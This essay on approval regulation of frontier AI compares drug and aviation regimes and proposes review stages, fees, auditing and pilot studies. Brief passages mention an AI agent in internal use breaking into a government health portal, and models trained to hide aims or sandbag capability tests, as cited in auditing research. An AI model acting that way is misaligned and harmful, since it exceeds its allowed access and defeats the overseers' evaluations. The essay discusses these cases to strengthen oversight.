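Approval avoids this problem because the regulator sets the standard directly instead of charging the firm. Henry and colleagues find that approval works better than liability when the outside benefit is large, and worse when it is small. A regulator with every tool available should use liability only when the outside benefit is below a certain level, to discourage firms from researching poor products in the hope of a lucky result. Above that level, it should drop liability and set somewhat lenient standards for approval and withdrawal, so that firms keep researching. They see this pattern in practice, with liability mattering most for ordinary products, less for aircraft and least for drugs.

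Frontier AI may well have large benefits for third parties, for example if it speeds up medical research. Under the approval model, the best policy would then be lenient approval without liability. But several of the model's assumptions fit AI poorly. Developers can hide test results and use an AI system internally before release. Harm may occur in a single day instead of building up slowly, and the damages could exceed everything the developer owns. Most importantly, the assumption that withdrawal ends the harm is false once people have copied the system's weights.

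That last assumption can have a large effect. Suppose a model stays useful for ten years, benefits society by 1 unit a year if it is safe and harms it by 4 units a year if it is dangerous, and the first year of use reveals which it is. If the regulator can withdraw the model after that year, release is worthwhile when the probability of safety is above 29%. If nobody can withdraw it, the threshold is 80%. Evidence that supports a 70% probability of safety would therefore justify selling access through the developer's servers but not publishing the weights. A 10% chance that someone steals the weights of a dangerous model during the first year would raise the lower threshold from 29% to 43%, so there is good reason to make security a condition of approval. Neither withdrawal nor security helps if the model can cause a catastrophe in its first week.

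Withdrawing a hosted model is possible but expensive, because other businesses have built products on it. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) studies activities that are expensive to reverse, including when a regulator should promise not to review them again. Such a promise would reassure an AI developer's customers, but it would be risky for a product whose abilities people are still discovering.

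Regulating only after release can also discourage firms from looking for harm. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models a firm that must divide its resources between developing a product and investigating its dangers, under a regulator that can act only once the product is on the market. If the rules lead the regulator to make efficient decisions, the firm does not investigate. When the expected harm is modest, the regulator tolerates a product whose harm is unknown, so finding the harm would only bring a fine. When the expected harm is large, the regulator bans a product whose harm is unknown, but the fine on a product with known harm takes all the profit, so the firm gains nothing by investigating. One remedy in the model is to keep fines low enough that firms profit from being honest. Approval offers another remedy, which the model leaves out,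 by making the investigation a condition of sale. The model also concerns products that are hard to modify, whereas a developer that can repair its AI model has more reason to look for faults.

### When to review a model

A regulator could review a model before training, before internal deployment or before release. Before training, there is no model to test, so the regulator can judge only the plan and the developer's security. Review before internal deployment would cover the period when only staff use the model. But engineers may work with dozens of interim versions, and waiting for approval to use each one would stop the work.

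Drug law uses weaker controls early and the strongest at the end, and an AI regulator could do the same. A developer would report a large training run and show that its data centres were secure. The developer would also give a week's notice before letting staff or agents use a model above a set level of ability. The regulator could order a hold on that use then or later, but only release would require its consent. The power to order a later hold matters because a model can cause harm while it is still in internal use, as when an OpenAI agent running inside the company broke into the Australian Medicare portal.

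### Who runs the tests

Developers know their models best but have a stake in the test results. The FDA lets drug sponsors run their own trials and then checks the results. The FAA delegates more. Henry and colleagues cite a 2015 official audit in which one aircraft manufacturer had approved about 90% of the design decisions for its own aircraft. Delegation drew severe criticism after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Boeing had not fully informed the FAA about the flight-control software involved.

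Government testers have less reason to favour the developer, but they are hard to recruit. According to a figure cited in *Certified Safe*, about 5% of people with AI doctorates work in government. The paper also raises doubts about private regulators that developers would choose and pay. There may be too few projects to support a competitive market, the regulators would have little reason to share what they learned, and each would hold valuable secrets.

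Another danger is letting manufacturers choose and pay the private bodies that certify their products, as Europe does for medical devices. In 2012 journalists from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* invented a hip implant with dangerous flaws and offered its paperwork to several of these bodies, one of which was prepared to approve it.

Auditors can become much more honest when the firms they audit no longer choose and pay them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this in Gujarat, India, where factories normally hired their own pollution auditors (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and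 the factories polluted less. An AI regulator could assign independent verification organisations in the same way. But evaluating a frontier model is much harder than measuring chimney smoke, so even honest auditors might miss dangers.

### The burden of proof and provisional approval

Since nobody can list every harm in advance, the law could divide the burden of proof. The developer would have to convince the regulator that its model does not pose any of the listed dangers, such as substantially helping with a biological attack. The regulator would need evidence of any other danger before it could refuse approval. This would limit arbitrary refusals, but the regulator would need to be able to add to the list quickly.

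The law must also specify what happens when the regulator misses its deadline. It could let the developer sell to a limited number of customers until the regulator decides, a compromise between automatic release and open-ended delay.

Provisional approval would use such a limited release to gather evidence. For example, a service might receive 100 million requests a day at full release and give one harmful answer in every 10 million. Opening it to 1% of that traffic for 30 days would produce 30 million requests and about three harmful answers, with a 95% chance of at least one. A full release would produce about 300 in the same time. A limited release works only if someone notices the harmful answers and the early customers resemble the later ones.

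Drug regulation shows why provisional approval should expire automatically. The FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A larger trial found no benefit in 2019, but the sponsor resisted withdrawal and the drug stayed on the market until 2023. If approval had expired unless the sponsor confirmed the benefit, the sponsor would have gained nothing by delaying.

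### Paying for the regulator

*Certified Safe* reports that industry fees provided $2.4 billion of the FDA's $4.6 billion budget for medical product safety in 2024, and that the median review time for a new drug fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022. The fees began in 1992. They paid for many of the extra reviewers and came with deadlines.

The AI Now Institute objects that the FDA must regularly submit its budgets to the companies that fund it, which gives those companies leverage over the agency. Review deadlines may also make approvals less safe. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline than among other drugs, although FDA analysts disputed the result.

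A levy on all large developers would weaken the link between a company's payment and the decision on its product. Congress could impose the levy and set the regulator's budget, so that the regulator never had to negotiate with the firms it reviewed. A regulator with 250 staff at $400,000 each would cost $100 million a year, or 0.2% of the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI alone committed to computing for 2026.

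### A complete scheme

*Certified Safe* combines many of these choices in one process, run by an imaginary Federal AI Administration:

| Phase | What the developer does | What it needs to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Ideation | Reports how much computation it plans to use | Plans above 10²⁶ operations enter the scheme |
| Before training | Describes the model, its expected abilities, the safety measures and the data centres | Authorisation to train |
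| Training | Trains under supervision and plans its tests | An agreed list of requirements and a test plan |
| Showing compliance | Runs the tests and argues from the results | A card stating how it may release the model |
| After release | Repeats tests, reports incidents and admits inspectors | Continued compliance |

A board of agency officials and independent experts decides at each stage. The regulator and the developer agree on the requirements while the model is still training, which saves time later. This follows the FAA, which starts from a general code and adds special conditions for unusual designs, including 32 for the Airbus A380. Aircraft requirements can be very exact. For example, emergency lights must work for at least ten minutes.

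If the model fails a requirement, the developer can offer more evidence, change the model and repeat many of the tests, or ask for a narrower release. A narrower release is a useful alternative to refusal because a model that is too risky for the public may be safe enough for selected security companies.

The regulator gets full access to the model and secretly chooses some of the developer's experiments to repeat. If the developer has falsified 10 of 200 results and the regulator repeats 20 experiments at random, it has about a 66% chance of picking at least one of the false results. If only one result is false, the chance is 10%. The regulator should therefore always repeat the tests its decision depends on and use the random sample to look for wider fraud.

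*Certified Safe* considers five of the difficulties deep: unauthorised deployment, writing a complete list of requirements, proving that a model meets each one, keeping the computation threshold up to date, and delay. Listing the requirements and proving that a model meets them are the core of approval regulation, so the scheme is better developed as a procedure than as a way of knowing that a model is safe. The paper expected each developer to release a new generation of models every one or two years. Leading developers now release models every couple of months, which leaves much less time to plan the tests during training.

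*Certified Safe* relies on aviation's safety record to support its scheme, citing only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010. That count leaves out the 737 MAX crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia, although the FAA had certified the aircraft. In January 2025, after the paper appeared, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people, though the airliner's design was not the cause.

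*Certified Safe* disagrees most with the AI Now Institute's preference for approving finished applications because their purpose is clear. It points out that a thief can steal a model, or its developer can use it internally, before any application exists. Each argument is sound for a different kind of harm. A health regulator is well placed to test an AI medical adviser, but it has no reason to examine the security of the data centre that holds the underlying model.

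### What delay costs

The classic case against drug approval is Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), a study of the 1962 amendments. Peltzman used earlier data to predict that about 41 new drugs a year would have appeared without the law, but only about 16 a year appeared between 1963 and 1970. Peltzman found little sign that patients had been wasting much money on ineffective drugs before 1962, and estimated that the law's net cost was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on drug purchases.

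Critics point out that the number of new drugs had been falling since 1959. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) compared the United States with Britain, where the rules were looser. During the 1960s the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. The law therefore probably explains only part of the American decline. Peltzman also relied largely on doctors' prescribing to judge which drugs worked. The FDA's later finding that more than 1,000 older products were ineffective suggests that doctors had often been wrong.

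There is good evidence that delaying drug approvals does harm. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues estimated in 2005 that the faster reviews funded by fees had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the years lost to drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons at no more than 56,000.

For AI, a fixed delay need not grow with each release. If every model waits 30 days and the developer works on the next one in the meantime, the public always gets models 30 days later than it otherwise would. Epoch AI's index of capability has been rising by 14 points a year, so a 30-day delay would keep the public about one point behind, and a ten-month review about 12. The larger risk, which Peltzman described, is that some products never appear because their developers cannot afford to produce the evidence required for approval. A regulator would have to look for abandoned projects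 as well as measure delays.

### Capture and political pressure

Regulators may come to serve the companies they oversee, especially if they hope to work for them later. Quick approvals for large companies do not prove this kind of capture, because a regulator with no bias towards industry may still favour larger, older producers, as Carpenter showed in *Protection Without Capture* (2004). An AI regulator could learn more by comparing how much trouble models cause after approval. If it approved models from familiar developers faster and they caused no more trouble than others, it was probably making good use of its experience with those developers, but if they caused more, it was probably too lenient.

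Politicians may also use a veto to reward friends or punish critics. In 2011, for example, the US health secretary overruled the FDA's decision to let girls of all ages buy an emergency contraceptive without a prescription. A federal judge reversed the restriction in 2013, finding that politics had driven it. The judge could do so because the FDA had kept a written record of the evidence. An AI statute should require a similar record, reasons for each refusal and a quick appeal. These protections are slow and incomplete, but Anthropic had fewer when the government restricted Fable 5 without an approval law.

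### Approval and freedom of speech

American courts are deeply suspicious of prior restraint, the requirement to get permission before speaking or publishing. Drug law mostly avoids this problem because pills are not speech, but software is harder to classify. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that export licensing of encryption source code was an unlawful prior restraint. It then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the question was settled. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

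If courts treat the release of a model as speech, approval could face strict conditions. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court said that a film censor must decide quickly, go to court itself to stop a film, and bear the burden of proof. Drug approval is powerful because the manufacturer bears that burden, and the last condition would shift it to the regulator.

Supporters can reply that the law would regulate what a model can do, not what it says. That argument is much stronger for a rule about building working cyberattacks than for a rule about political bias. The AI Now Institute suggests that controlling sales may be legally safer than controlling marketing. This would help most with paid services. Publishing weights for free looks more like publishing a book, so an approval requirement may be hardest to defend legally for these releases, where mistakes are also hardest to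 reverse.

### Developers outside the regime

A foreign drug company needs FDA approval to sell in the United States, and an AI law could treat foreign developers the same way. It could also stop American cloud companies from hosting unapproved models and government suppliers from using them. These rules would affect many business users but not someone who downloads a model to a private computer.

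Cooperation between regulators could reduce the number of reviews and bring developers from other countries under review. American and European aviation regulators accept much of each other's work, although the European regulator insisted on its own review before the 737 MAX could fly in Europe again. A developer that wants no customers in any participating country would still have no reason to apply. That is a good reason not to promise too much from approval, and to pair it with better defences against models that no regulator has reviewed.

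### Studies that would inform the choice

Researchers and governments could test many of these claims before Congress creates a permanent regulator:

| Study | Condition tested | Result that would change the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Blind trials with planted faults | Observability | If evaluators miss serious faults even with full access, rely on security and limited release instead of test-based approval |
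| Approved and unapproved releases compared | Identifiability of harms | If approved models do as much harm, drop the veto and keep the monitoring |
| Measured review times and errors | Concentration, meaning few enough applicants for careful review | If queues are long or panels often disagree, use notification for all but the gravest dangers |
| Pilots with an expiry date | Observability under a real veto | If developers produce no better evidence than under disclosure laws, let the veto lapse |
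| Comparison with aviation and devices | Identifiability of a changing product and its responsible firm | If preapproved changes cause more failures, require a new review for each major change |

Blind trials could start first, since they need no new law. The outside auditors that the White House has told developers to hire could take part. Organisers would give each team a mixture of sound models and models with a planted fault, such as a hidden aim or a concealed ability, without saying which are which. The sound models are essential because they show how often a team reports faults that aren't there. Without them, a team could get a perfect score by failing every model.

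Researchers have run small trials of whether testers can detect hidden aims and abilities in AI models. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the weights or the training data, failed. But in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor and colleagues found that testers could not reliably identify models trained to hide their abilities. A larger trial could give government staff, private auditors and the developer's own testers the same models and vary how much access each team had.

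The trial would have to be fairly large. In the running example, one pass justifies approval only if the test misses no more than about 22% of dangerous models. A team that missed 4 faulty models out of 20 might have a true miss rate from 6% to 44%. If it missed 20 out of 200, the range would be 6% to 15%, which is below the 22% limit. Planted faults may also be easier to find than those that arise naturally, so the regulator would learn more from a team's failure than from its success.

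Comparing approved and unapproved releases is hard because developers might submit only their safest models. A fairer method is to bring developers into the approval scheme in random order, or to compare models just above and just below the threshold for review. Outside researchers should look for incidents in both groups in the same way, because a regulator will find more problems in the models it watches.

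There may be too few AI models to show quickly whether approval reduces serious incidents. If approval cut the share of models with a serious incident in their first year from 40% to 20%, researchers would need about 80 models with approval and 80 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 30 releases a year, that would take more than five years. They would do better to measure more frequent events, such as successful attempts to get past a model's safeguards, though these are less closely related to catastrophe.

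To measure errors, a regulator could send some dossiers to two panels that do not consult each other. The organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, tried this with 166 papers in 2014. The two committees disagreed on 26% of them. Random decisions at the same acceptance rate would have produced disagreement on about 35%. If panels reviewing AI models did no better, developers could reasonably complain that approval depended partly on chance. The regulator should also record how long each dossier waited for the regulator's staff and how long it waited for the developer, because only the first delay shows a need for more reviewers.

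The regulator would learn less easily about good models it had refused than about bad models it had approved. If supervision could contain the danger, the developer could release a refused model to a few supervised customers so that the regulator could check whether the harm it feared appeared.

A two-year pilot could give the regulator a real veto over hosted models, limited to one or two dangers. At 30 applications a year, it would produce about 60 decisions. Congress would state beforehand which results would justify renewal, such as developers revealing more failed tests and reviews averaging less than 30 days. The pilot would be easier to accept if the law expired automatically, but developers might hold back a troublesome model until then. Requiring review of any model trained during the pilot, even if it is released after the law expires, would reduce that temptation.

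Existing records from other industries could provide evidence sooner. Researchers could compare recalls of medical devices whose makers had an approved plan for changes with recalls of similar devices that needed a new submission for each change. In aviation, they could compare faults in parts that manufacturers certified themselves with faults in parts that the FAA examined directly. Both comparisons would have to adjust for differences in risk, because regulators usually keep the riskiest cases for themselves.

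Evidence from medical devices also bears on whether government or private bodies should approve frontier AI. Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016), writing in the *BMJ*, found that 27% of devices approved first in Europe, by private certifiers, later had a safety alert or recall, compared with 14% of those approved first in the United States, by a government agency. The difference remained after they adjusted for the type of device. But European patients got many devices earlier, so the comparison favours government review of AI only if the extra safety is worth the delay.
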